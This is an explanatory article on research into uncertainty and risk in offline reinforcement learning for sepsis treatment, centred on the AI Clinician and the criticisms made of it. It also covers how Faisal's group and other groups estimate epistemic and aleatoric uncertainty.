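# Aldo Faisal's group on uncertainty and risk in reinforcement learning for medical treatment

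## The AI Clinician and the safety objections to it

Aldo Faisal's Brain and Behaviour Lab at Imperial College London is part of both the computing and bioengineering departments. It works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Faisal and his co-workers tried the method on insulin dosing and anaesthesia before working with intensive care doctors on sepsis.

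Sepsis is organ failure caused by an abnormal response to infection. In its worst form, septic shock, blood pressure stays low even after the patient has received fluid through a drip, and over 40% of these patients die in hospital. Doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg by giving fluid until it stops helping, then starting a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*). Too much fluid is harmful, and doctors still disagree about how to balance fluid and vasopressors and about whether one pressure target suits every patient.

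### How the AI Clinician learned to dose

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues looked for that balance in hospital records. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into 4-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including blood pressure, laboratory results and age. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 states, each grouping patients in a similar condition. Two further states, discharge and death, end the course of treatment.

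An action is a pair of doses, one of fluids and one of vasopressors. The designers divided each into five levels, the lowest being "none", which makes 25 combinations. The reward came only at the end, and was plus 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total discounted reward of one course of treatment, and the value of a policy is its average return.

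To find a good policy the program first needs to know where each action leads, and it estimates this by counting. If doctors gave a certain dose 100 times in one state, and 30 of those patients were in a certain other state four hours later, the probability of that transition is 0.3. The value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + 0.99 · V(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, T is the transition probability, R the reward and V the value of carrying on from s′. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The program starts from a random policy, computes these values, switches every state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until nothing changes. It never gives a dose to anyone. Learning a policy in this way, from a fixed set of past records and without trying anything new, is offline reinforcement learning.

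As a safeguard, the AI Clinician's designers discarded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the records, so the system could not recommend a dose in a state where doctors had tried it fewer than five times.

The paper's main result came from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The team built 500 versions of the model, kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on held-out Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients had been on vasopressors 17% of the time and would have been on them 30% of the time under the new policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual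 doses were close to the recommended ones.

Without the discount, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 22%, and 84.5 to about 8%. This conversion is rough (actual hospital mortality in the test group was 16.4%), but it indicates the size of the claimed improvement. Attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for more than a decade. Faisal went further in Imperial College London's publicity article, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, comparing the roughly 15,000 patients an intensive care doctor sees in a career with the nearly 100,000 he said the system had learned from. Most of those 100,000 were test patients, and each version of the policy learned from 13,666 admissions, somewhat fewer than the doctor's 15,000 patients.

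### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single number such as 84.5 does not show. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that comes from chance in the patient and the world. Two patients with the same readings may get the same dose, and one recovers while the other dies. Even a million more records would not make a third patient's outcome certain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or an imperfect model. If doctors have rarely given a drug to a certain type of patient, little is known about its average effect on such patients, and more records would help.

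A doctor should watch the patient closely when aleatoric uncertainty is high, but has reason to disregard the recommendation when epistemic uncertainty is high. The 2018 AI Clinician did not report either type of uncertainty with its recommended doses.

### Luck with rarely tried doses

The program picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and when few patients have received a dose, its estimate may be highest by chance. Suppose that a fifth of the patients in some state will die whatever dose they receive. If five patients in that state receive a given dose, the chance that all five survive is about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power). If ten doses have been tried on five patients each, the chance that at least one dose has no deaths is about 98%. This is a simplification, because real values also depend on what happens in later states, but it shows that requiring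 at least five observations gives little protection against choosing a dose that only did well by chance.

The group defends the AI Clinician on the grounds that it mostly recommends common doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, they had taken it 5% of the time or less. The average state holds roughly 260 four-hour steps, so 5% is only about 13 steps.

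They also simulated 2.5 million patients in the model under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a good check on how well the model describes ordinary care, but it hardly tests the rare doses, because the simulated patients seldom receive them under that policy.

There is evidence that sepsis records do not always determine which dose is best. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, a sensitivity analysis of a different algorithm on the same kind of problem, found that learned policies could change significantly with the input variables, the reward, the time step and the random seed. A random seed contains no medical information, so if the recommended dose changes with the seed, the data did not determine it. To answer the objection, a developer would have to estimate the epistemic uncertainty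 of every recommended dose and show that the dose still ranks above the alternatives after a penalty for that uncertainty.

### Reasons for treatment that the records leave out

Doctors choose doses based on the patient's condition. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson et al., 2019), which Faisal and Komorowski co-wrote, gives the standard example of very sick patients, who may get fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse. An analysis that doesn't adjust for how sick they were will associate early fluids with harm. This problem, called confounding, is worse in a series of decisions than in a single one, because each dose alters both the patient and the next choice of dose.

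Grouping patients into states can introduce confounding by severity of illness even when the records show how ill each patient was. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes how a state can mix sicker patients, who get aggressive treatment and die more often, with less sick patients, who get little treatment and survive. The model does not distinguish between them, so it favours the lighter treatment for all of them. This bias should push a policy towards less fluid and less vasopressor. The AI Clinician's advice to give less fluid is consistent with this bias, so it deserves some suspicion. The bias would not explain the system's advice to give more vasopressor.

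One such explanation could be how doctors treat dying patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop vasopressors because the patient is moving to comfort care, and that the records have no label for this. When a low dose is followed by a death, an algorithm may therefore attribute the death to the low dose. Komorowski and his co-authors knew of the problem in 2018 and excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This rule catches the most obvious cases but misses, for instance, a patient who lives two days after the drugs stop.

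Other gaps have no such workaround. Habli and colleagues mention fluid loss that cannot be recorded electronically. Based on the chart, the program might recommend more fluid when the doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

More records of the same kind would not remove the confounding. They would give a more precise but still wrong answer, and an uncertainty estimate that shrinks as cases accumulate would understate the error. A developer would have to show that the records include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, calculate how strong a hidden factor would need to be to overturn the recommendation, or randomise patients.

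### Scoring a policy on other doctors' patients

The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 comes from weighted importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight. For every step of a patient's stay, the method divides the probability that the new policy would have chosen the actual dose by the probability that doctors would have chosen it, then multiplies these ratios together. Patients whose treatment agrees with the new policy get large weights, and the rest get weights close to zero.

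Doctors rarely match the AI policy at every step. If they chose the recommended dose half the time at each step, only about one in 16,000 patients with 14 steps would have treatment that matched throughout. The team avoided discarding nearly every patient by letting the AI policy take its preferred action 99% of the time and any other action the remaining 1%. Still, a single disagreement can cut a patient's statistical weight by a factor of a thousand or more.

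Gottesman and colleagues therefore tell readers to ask how large the dataset effectively was. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a patient's weight. It equals the number of patients when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one patient dominates. For one sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients, it was a few dozen. Gottesman and colleagues concluded that the method is most reliable for refining existing practice, whereas a policy that would nearly double the time patients spend on vasopressors is a large departure from it.

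The sharpest public criticism of the AI Clinician came a month later from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that in most of the 2018 paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They blamed the evaluation, in which a patient who dies despite good treatment lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the score of a policy that would have done something else. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors in the hard cases. They also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while their program advised no treatment.

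Komorowski and colleagues replied, correctly, that this was a different model, trained on a different group of patients, and that one patient proves nothing. They agreed that the method scores the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. That shows the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-treatment policy, but not that the patients who happened to match its advice resemble the rest. Reporting an effective sample size and describing those patients would have been a better answer. Jeter's group was wrong, though, to suggest that the program learns from the importance weights. Komorowski's team used the weights only to pick one model out of 500.

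The two sides were closer on deployment than their tone suggests. Jeter's group warned of great harm if hospitals used the system on patients. In its reply, Faisal's group called the system "nowhere near ready" as a medical device and asked for prospective testing.

This weakness persists. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of a learned policy for preventing clots after stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, when a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. For sepsis, *EHR-MPC* (2026) still calls off-policy evaluation a substantial challenge. Its alternative, testing policies on simulated patients, avoids the weights but makes the result depend on the simulator. The paper treats neither test as sufficient alone, but considers a policy more trustworthy if it does well on both. Agreement between the tests would still not address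 confounding if both drew on the same records.

### The order of events inside four hours

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 55 mmHg at 8:00 a.m. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and by 9:15 the pressure has risen to 75, where it stays until noon. The average over the four hours is about 69. If the data processing takes both the state and the dose from this window, the record shows a patient with an acceptable pressure who received a vasopressor. The algorithm then treats 69 as the pressure the doctor was responding to, even though it is partly the effect of the drug.

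This causes two problems. During training, the algorithm pairs the dose with a state that the patient reached only because of the dose, so it may learn that vasopressors are good for people with normal blood pressure. At the bedside, the program has only past readings, so at nine o'clock it would look up a patient with a pressure of 55, although the same case was assigned to a different state in the training data.

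Jeter and colleagues described the problem in 2019 with much the same example. It is a form of look-ahead bias, in which information from after a decision leaks into the description of the patient before the decision. *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) is about this problem.

The AI Clinician's published methods fit the pattern. The team averaged vital signs within each 4-hour step and defined the action as the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in that step. In one related check, they moved the results of slow laboratory tests four hours later in the test data, because the database files results under the time of sampling, before a doctor could have read them. The policy's estimated value barely changed. But the check left out blood pressure, which responds to vasopressors within minutes, and the team did not retrain the policy for it. In their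 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and defended it as a first compromise between the available data and the need to follow rapid changes, but they did not address the order of events within a step.

Describing the patient by the previous window instead can reverse the order of events. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, did this with a simulator of type 1 diabetes, and in one simulated patient a rise in insulin that had followed a meal appeared before it. They trained the same algorithms on data with the original, irregular decision times and on data averaged into 2-hour or 4-hour windows, then tested the resulting policies on simulated patients. Policies trained with the original timing did best, and those trained on 4-hour windows did worst. Off-policy evaluation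 on the averaged data predicted 1.5-fold to threefold improvements for policies that did no better than the treatment they had learned from, or did worse.

The result is hard to dismiss because a simulator, unlike hospital records, lets researchers compare the predicted value with the real one. But the result does not carry over directly to the AI Clinician, because the simulated patients had continuous insulin doses and few measured variables, and Frost and colleagues used an evaluation method that learns values from the records instead of reweighting patients.

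*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The ranking varied with the learning set-up, but policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. With shorter steps, the recorded state of a patient before a dose is less likely to include that dose's effects, though this can still happen with one-hour steps if the drug works in minutes. To answer the objection for the AI Clinician, someone would have to rebuild its data so that each state contains only what was known before the dose, retrain the policy, and count the states in which the recommended dose changes.

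## Measuring how uncertain a learned treatment policy is

The 2018 AI Clinician estimated only the average return to expect after giving each dose in each state. Festor and colleagues estimated the whole distribution of returns and split its spread into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Three years later, Faisal's group reported that the epistemic part did not measure what it should, and replaced the method.

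### The 2021 method

The method adapts an algorithm that William Clements and co-workers published in 2019. It describes the distribution of returns by its quantiles. For instance, one in ten courses of treatment has a return below the 10% quantile. A neural network takes a patient's state x and an action a and outputs N quantiles, y₁ to y_N, from lowest to highest.

Training compares each output with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted returns that the network currently predicts for the next state. For the 90% quantile, the penalty for an output one unit too low is nine times the penalty for an output one unit too high, so the output settles at the point with 90% of returns below it.

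One network gives one distribution and no idea of how different that distribution might have been. The method therefore trains several networks and treats them as draws from a posterior over θ, the networks' parameters. It then computes two variances:

σ²(epistemic) = E_i [ Var_θ ( y_i(θ, x, a) ) ]

σ²(aleatoric) = Var_i [ E_θ ( y_i(θ, x, a) ) ]

The epistemic variance is how much the networks differ on each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric variance is how far apart the quantiles lie after each one is averaged over the networks.

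Suppose two networks each predict three quantiles for a dose. The first predicts 0, 0.5 and 1, and the second predicts 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. Each prediction is 0.1 away from the networks' mean for that quantile, so the epistemic variance is 0.01. The aleatoric variance is the variance of the averaged quantiles (0.1, 0.6 and 1.1), which is about 0.167, so most of the spread in this example comes from randomness in the patient's response.

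The formulas don't include the number of patients, so if both networks had output (0, 0.5, 1), the epistemic variance would have been zero regardless of how many such patients were in the records.

### Tests in grid worlds and on sepsis data

Festor and colleagues first tried the measure in grid worlds, small simulated boards on which a program learns to move towards a goal square by square. One was a 7 by 7 board with no randomness. The program learned from a stored collection of its past moves, in which the team included only 1% of its moves out of the central square. The central square then showed high epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed small everywhere, as it should when the board has no randomness.

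The other board, 2 squares by 6, had a cliff between the start and the goal, and wind pushed the program downwards 20% of the time, whatever move it chose. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could do the most damage and fell towards the goal, where the wind had fewer chances left to push the program. Epistemic uncertainty was higher in the top right squares, which the program had seldom reached because it kept falling off the cliff.

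The team then applied the method to the AI Clinician's 752 states and 25 actions. Epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in states with many visits and high only in states with few visits, which seems right for a measure of missing knowledge.

The paper also sketches a screen for the intensive care team. Beside the recommended dose, it would show a confidence score, derived from epistemic uncertainty, and the likely variability of the patient's outcome, derived from aleatoric uncertainty. A low confidence score would prompt the doctor to ask for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues also suggested that doctors could concentrate on patients whose cases are most uncertain and leave the others "under the care" of the AI. That use depends entirely on low estimates of epistemic uncertainty being trustworthy.

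### Why the measure shrank without more data

In *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, Valdettaro and Faisal (2024) found that the 2021 method's measure of epistemic uncertainty did not reflect how much data it had. They ran the method on datasets of different sizes from a windy grid world, kept the policy fixed, and tracked the epistemic standard deviation over 10,000 training steps. It fell as the training error fell, and ended small in every visited state, even with the smallest dataset, which had 25 observed transitions in a world with 80 possible ones.

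This is because the networks all trained in the same estimated world, which the researchers built by taking the relative frequencies of observed transitions as probabilities. Training there could continue indefinitely, so the networks converged on the same returns, and their remaining differences reflected unfinished training. The differences did not show errors in the estimated world, because those errors affected every network alike.

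The 2021 results are compatible with this. On the 7 by 7 board, the team had limited the training examples for the central square, so the networks had little training there and still differed. In the sepsis test, the paper's text describes the visits as coming from the retrospective data, but according to the plot's caption, the team counted them by sampling courses of treatment under the learned policy. If the caption is right, the plot compares epistemic uncertainty with how often the policy leads to a state, which is closer to a measure of how much the networks trained on that state than to a count of patients. The team had written in the 2021 paper that high epistemic uncertainty could mean either too little data or poor convergence, but their experiments could not distinguish the two.

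The distinction matters a great deal when a program learns offline, because it can replay the same five patients' records a million times. The 2021 measure would then indicate high confidence in a dose that almost nobody has received. The distinction hardly matters for a program that learns by acting in the real world, since each new visit to a state provides both training and new data.

### Sampling possible worlds

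The group first presented the replacement in a 2023 workshop paper, *Finite-state Offline Reinforcement Learning with Moment-based Bayesian Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. It drops the neural networks. With only 752 states, the group can work directly on the table of transition probabilities and determine which tables are compatible with the records.

Take one dose in one state. The unknowns are the probabilities θ_j of moving to each possible next state j, which must add up to one. A Dirichlet distribution gives a probability density to every such set of numbers. If the prior is a Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter α for every next state, and n_j patients went to state j, the posterior is

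p(θ | data) ∝ Π_j θ_j^(n_j + α − 1).

The parameter α acts like a number of imaginary patients counted in each next state before any real patients are counted. With α = 1, the prior is uniform.

The algorithm draws a complete world from this posterior, with one set of transition probabilities for every dose in every state. In that world the average return needs no simulation, because the values under a fixed policy satisfy one linear equation per state. In matrix form the solution is

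v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r,

where r lists the rewards, γ is the discount factor and T holds the transition probabilities under the policy. The variance of the return obeys equations of the same kind, as Matthew Sobel showed in 1982:

var = (I − γ²T)⁻¹ u, with u_i = Σ_j T_ij (r_i + γv_j)² − v_i².

Here u_i is the variance that the next step alone contributes. The discount factor appears squared because variances scale with the square of the quantity. The algorithm repeats both calculations for many sampled worlds M and combines them by the law of total variance:

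Var G = Var_M ( E[G | M] ) + E_M ( Var[G | M] ).

The left side is the total variance of the return G. The first term on the right is the epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the average return varies across plausible worlds. The second is the aleatoric uncertainty, which is how much returns vary within a world, averaged over the worlds.

The effect appears even in a single decision where the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death and the prior is uniform. If 4 of 5 patients survive, the posterior mean for survival is 0.71, with an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.16. If 400 of 500 survive, the mean is 0.80 and the epistemic standard deviation is about 0.018. The aleatoric standard deviation is similar in both groups, 0.42 in the small one and 0.40 in the large one, because the next patient may still live or die. Survival is 80% in both sets of records, so networks fully trained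 on the observed frequencies would give the same answer for both, with almost no epistemic uncertainty.

The new formula also divides the total differently. Suppose one network predicts returns of (0, 0.5, 1) and another predicts (0.25, 0.5, 0.75). The average return is the same, and only the spread differs. The 2021 formula gives an epistemic variance of about 0.01, while the law of total variance gives zero. A doctor who wants to know whether a dose works on average needs the second definition, but it does not measure uncertainty about how risky the dose is.

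Valdettaro and Faisal tested the algorithm on a grid world with a cliff, where they could control the strength of the wind and the amount of data. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew, and aleatoric uncertainty rose with the wind. These are the right trends, but they don't show that an epistemic standard deviation of, say, 0.1 is the right size. The size depends on the prior, and the choice of prior matters a good deal on patient data.

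On the sepsis data, the aleatoric standard deviation was less informative than assumed in the 2021 screen design. With a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and almost no discounting, the return is close to 1 with survival probability p and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). A doctor who has read "80% survival" on the screen learns almost nothing from an aleatoric standard deviation of 0.4. Valdettaro and Faisal expected this relation and pointed out that it would not hold for more general rewards. If the reward also counted organ damage or days on a ventilator, the standard deviation would add information.

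The time needed to solve the equations for each sampled world grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states makes it take eight times as long. This is manageable for 752 states, but the method cannot directly handle much finer descriptions of patients.

### How other groups estimate uncertainty

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, had already combined a Dirichlet posterior with the law of total variance to decide when a program should hand over to a clinician. At each step, their method uses many sampled models of the environment to compare handing over now with waiting one more step, and includes a fixed penalty for the clinician's time. The program hands over if doing so now is better in a large enough share of the models.

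They tested this on synthetic data, a diabetes simulator and HIV records, but not on sepsis data. In one HIV case, the program deferred 34% of the time and reached an estimated value of 14.8, compared with 14.1 for the expert policy alone and 5.8 for the machine policy alone. With one sampled world, which amounts to ignoring epistemic uncertainty, the value dropped to 9.3. The number of sampled worlds made little difference on the synthetic and diabetes data. At one deferral in the diabetes simulator, epistemic uncertainty made up 1% of the total variance, so more data would hardly have helped.

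Joshi and colleagues simulate courses of treatment in each sampled world instead of solving equations. Valdettaro and Faisal estimate that in their grid world, each simulated course would need around 100,000 steps to be comparably accurate, because a discount factor of 0.999 keeps very distant rewards relevant. This worst-case argument has less force for sepsis, where a recorded stay has fewer than 20 steps. The simulations also let the transition probabilities change over time, which the exact equations do not.

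For sepsis, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the records, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one, then learn the values again and repeat. Each round uses a different sample of patients, so the spread of the results reflects the amount of data, which the 2021 measure does not. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, from Johns Hopkins University, used 100 rounds to sort doses into three groups: accepted, rejected and never observed. A doctor would see a range of acceptable doses, which is more useful than a single recommendation with a score beside it.

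However, the bootstrap underestimates uncertainty when the few patients who received a dose all happened to survive. If five patients received a dose and all survived, every resample of those patients contains only survivors, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. For the same five patients, the Dirichlet posterior with a uniform prior gives a mean survival probability of 0.86 and an epistemic standard deviation of 0.12.

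The Johns Hopkins study also reports, with 99% confidence, that 69.9% of the doctors' actions were suboptimal. This figure deserves little weight because the study treated its 100 bootstrap rounds as independent observations when testing whether a dose had lower values than the recommended dose. The analyst chooses the number of rounds, and with enough of them any difference becomes significant without any new patient data. By a rough calculation, a dose could be judged suboptimal even if it had the higher value in about a third of random pairings of rounds.

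Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the screen that Festor and colleagues had sketched. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, they trained networks on bootstrap samples and designed a system that would show doctors the distribution of outcomes for each of nine treatments, updated every hour. For patients who later died, the distributions had two peaks, one near death and one near survival, as early as 48 hours before death. Epistemic uncertainty rose as patients deteriorated, making the system least reliable for those who most need a good decision. The team attributed the rise to the rarity and variety of such states.

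*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses quantiles of the return distribution to evaluate sepsis treatment policies on MIMIC-III, including one that always gives high doses and one that always gives low doses.

### Certainty about a biased answer

All these estimates assume that the records accurately reflect what each dose does. This assumption can fail when one state includes both mild and severe cases. Suppose a high dose raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 50% to 60% in severe ones, but 80% of the patients who get it are severe cases, compared with 25% of those who get the low dose. The records will then tend to show 67% survival with the high dose and 80% with the low one.

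With five patients per dose, each estimate has an epistemic standard deviation of at least 0.16, so the 13-point gap means little. With 500 patients per dose, the gap is nearly five times its own epistemic standard deviation, and the posterior probability that the high dose is better is less than one in 100,000. Every step of the calculation is correct, but the extra patients have only removed the large standard deviation that warned against relying on the gap.

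The Johns Hopkins team acknowledged that the bootstrap cannot detect bias in the training data. Nanayakkara and colleagues had a related problem when their networks recommended vasopressors for dying patients far more often than doctors gave them. The result barely changed when the team required a set share of the networks to agree. They attributed the difference to unrecorded decisions to stop extraordinary measures. Agreement among networks does not show that the data they were all trained on is complete.

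Errors of timing behave in the same way: more records only give a more precise estimate of the wrong transition.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, tried to measure the uncertainty caused by hidden confounding. They trained several models that all reproduced the records but made different assumptions about a hidden factor affecting both treatment and outcome. They then estimated a policy's value under each model and called the variance between these estimates delphic uncertainty. In a sepsis simulation, they hid whether each patient had diabetes. Adding data reduced epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty, which grew with the hidden factor's influence on treatment. Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects the hidden diabetes confounded.

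Delphic uncertainty can alert a doctor to hidden factors that the Dirichlet posterior cannot detect, but only if the chosen models can represent them. Pace and colleagues used a limited set of models with different priors and designs, and they could check the result because they had hidden the variables themselves. If nobody recorded a factor, the result cannot be checked this way, and low delphic uncertainty may only mean that the models were too similar.

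## Choosing treatments that the data support

If all five patients given a rare dose survived, and 400 of 500 given a common dose did, a uniform prior yields posterior mean survival rates of 86% and 80% respectively. A program that maximises average value over the posterior therefore picks the rare dose, even though the epistemic standard deviation for that dose is about seven times as large.

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate can make the program more cautious. If the penalty is one epistemic standard deviation, the common dose leads by 78% to 73%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such penalties as a design principle of offline learning. A program that can act in the world benefits from trying uncertain actions because it learns from the results, but an offline program gets no new results to correct an estimate that is too high.

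Another way is to keep maximising the average but use a more pessimistic prior. If the prior is equivalent to having seen four deaths and one survivor, estimated survival is 79% for the common dose and 60% for the other. Since 2024, Faisal's group has used methods that maximise average value over the posterior and rely entirely on the prior to guard against thin data.

### Average, worst case or bad tail

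Valdettaro and Faisal base their choice on Bayesian decision theory, in which the best decision for a given prior and dataset is the one with the highest posterior expected value. This argument is strong when the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, because giving up expected value to reduce uncertainty then means more expected deaths. But the argument depends on having the right prior.

The main alternative is to choose the policy that does best in the worst plausible world. In arguing against this approach, the group cites Xu and Mannor, who warned in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) that it can give mediocre results in every plausible world. Xu and Mannor also objected that the set of plausible worlds often rests on an ad hoc criterion, which is true of many priors too.

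Xu and Mannor computed a range of policies that trade performance under the best guess against performance in the worst case. In a simulated machine maintenance problem, policies that relied on the best guess did well on mean cost but worse when the score penalised large deviations heavily. They concluded that risk-averse decision makers could benefit from considering both the best guess and the worst case.

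The percentile criterion is a compromise that maximises the value a policy reaches with, say, 95% posterior probability. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so researchers approximate it, often by taking the worst case over a set of likely worlds. Such a set can be much too large. In an example from *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one outcome has a mean probability of about 5%, and the user asks for 80% confidence. The set includes a world where that outcome has a probability of 18%, although the posterior probability that it is that high is less than 2%.

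Other researchers use conditional value at risk, which is the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows that this measure does not ensure safety if the program treats the observed frequencies as accurate. In its driving task, the records contain only a few observations of a hazard on a shortcut. A risk-averse program that used the observed crash rate was unsafe for as long as the hazard was underrepresented in the records. A program with the same objective that used a set of plausible crash rates avoided the shortcut.

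Caution does not always lower average performance. In an HIV treatment simulator, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) trained programs offline on a mixture of the mean and the worst tenth of returns. These programs did better than risk-neutral programs on both measures.

Valdettaro and Faisal object to risk measures on practical grounds. The best policy under such a measure generally depends on the patient's whole history and may be inconsistent over time, so that a later recommendation contradicts the plan that justified an earlier one. Applying a risk measure to one patient's total return also achieves little when the only reward is for survival, because the mean survival probability already determines the spread of returns and the ranking of doses stays the same. The measure would favour the common dose in the opening example only if it were applied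 to the survival probability itself, across plausible worlds.

Some Bayesian researchers want less pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a gambler with two slot machines and records for only one of them, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently conservative program plays that machine forever. The paper's Bayesian program briefly tries the other machine and stays with it if it pays better, so it can gain much more from a better machine than it loses by trying a worse one.

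In intensive care, trying the other machine means experimenting on a patient. Valdettaro and Faisal rule this out and look for fixed policies that depend only on the patient's current state. Without exploration, the choice between the two machines depends entirely on the prior mean for the untried one. Researchers still disagree about whether offline methods should be pessimistic. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) drops pessimism because it limits adaptability, while *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats pessimism as a requirement for using Bayesian methods offline.

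### Optimising over many possible worlds

The 2024 algorithm starts from the policy that would be best if the posterior mean transition probabilities were the true ones. It softens this policy by giving the preferred dose in each state a probability of 90% and splitting the remaining 10% among the other doses. Then it averages the policy's value over a batch of sampled worlds, as in the uncertainty calculation. Because the value is a smooth function of the dose probabilities, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each probability would alter the average. It adjusts the probabilities slightly to raise the average, draws new worlds, and repeats.

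Drawing new worlds at every step keeps the policy from overfitting to one small sample. The procedure can still stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy but a very different policy would be better.

Valdettaro and Faisal use a casino to show why the policy has to be able to mix actions. Each round in the casino costs 1 unit, and the player can play or leave. A win pays 10 units and ends the game, and a loss leads to another round. The discount factor is 0.99. There are two equally likely worlds: in one the player always wins, in the other never. If the player plays with probability π in each round, the average value is

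V(π) = ½ · [ (−1 + 9.9π) − 1 / (1 − 0.99π) ].

The first part is the value in the winning world, and the second is the expected cost in the losing world. Never playing gives −1 under the paper's formula, although the paper prints 1. Always playing gives −45.55, because in the losing world the player pays forever. The best policy plays with probability about 0.69 and has a value of about 1.34.

The example also shows why averaging the worlds before choosing a policy can produce a very poor policy. In the averaged world, the player wins half of all rounds, and always playing appears to be worth about 7.8. But in the losing world, this policy never stops playing, a risk that is absent from the averaged world.

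Mixing helps here because it partly makes up for a lack of memory. A player who could remember would play once and leave after a loss, which would do even better, with a value of about 3.5. But this policy learns by experimenting, which the group wants to avoid with patients. Mixing is also awkward in a hospital because two patients in the same state could randomly get different recommendations.

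Valdettaro and Faisal tested the algorithm on small generated problems with five states and five actions, where the true dynamics were known. They sampled each action in each state between one and ten times, with 250 problems for each dataset size, and evaluated the learned policies under the true dynamics. The algorithm clearly beat policies based on observed frequencies or on averaged transition probabilities when data were scarce. With more data, the simpler policies caught up, and the one based on averaged probabilities was sometimes slightly better. An earlier approximation by Delage and Mannor, which assumes that posterior uncertainty is small, was consistently a little worse than the new algorithm.

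These tests favoured a Bayesian method that started with a flat prior, because the true transition probabilities were drawn from the same flat Dirichlet distribution. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for patients with sepsis.

### How a prior made rare treatments attractive

For the sepsis data, Valdettaro and Faisal first assumed that a patient could move from any state to any of the 752 states. They chose the prior weight α that made the recorded transitions most probable, which was 0.072 per state. Over 752 states, this adds up to about 54 imaginary patients. If a dose has five recorded transitions, about 91% of the posterior probability is on outcomes that nobody observed after that dose. With 500 transitions, that share is at most about 10%.

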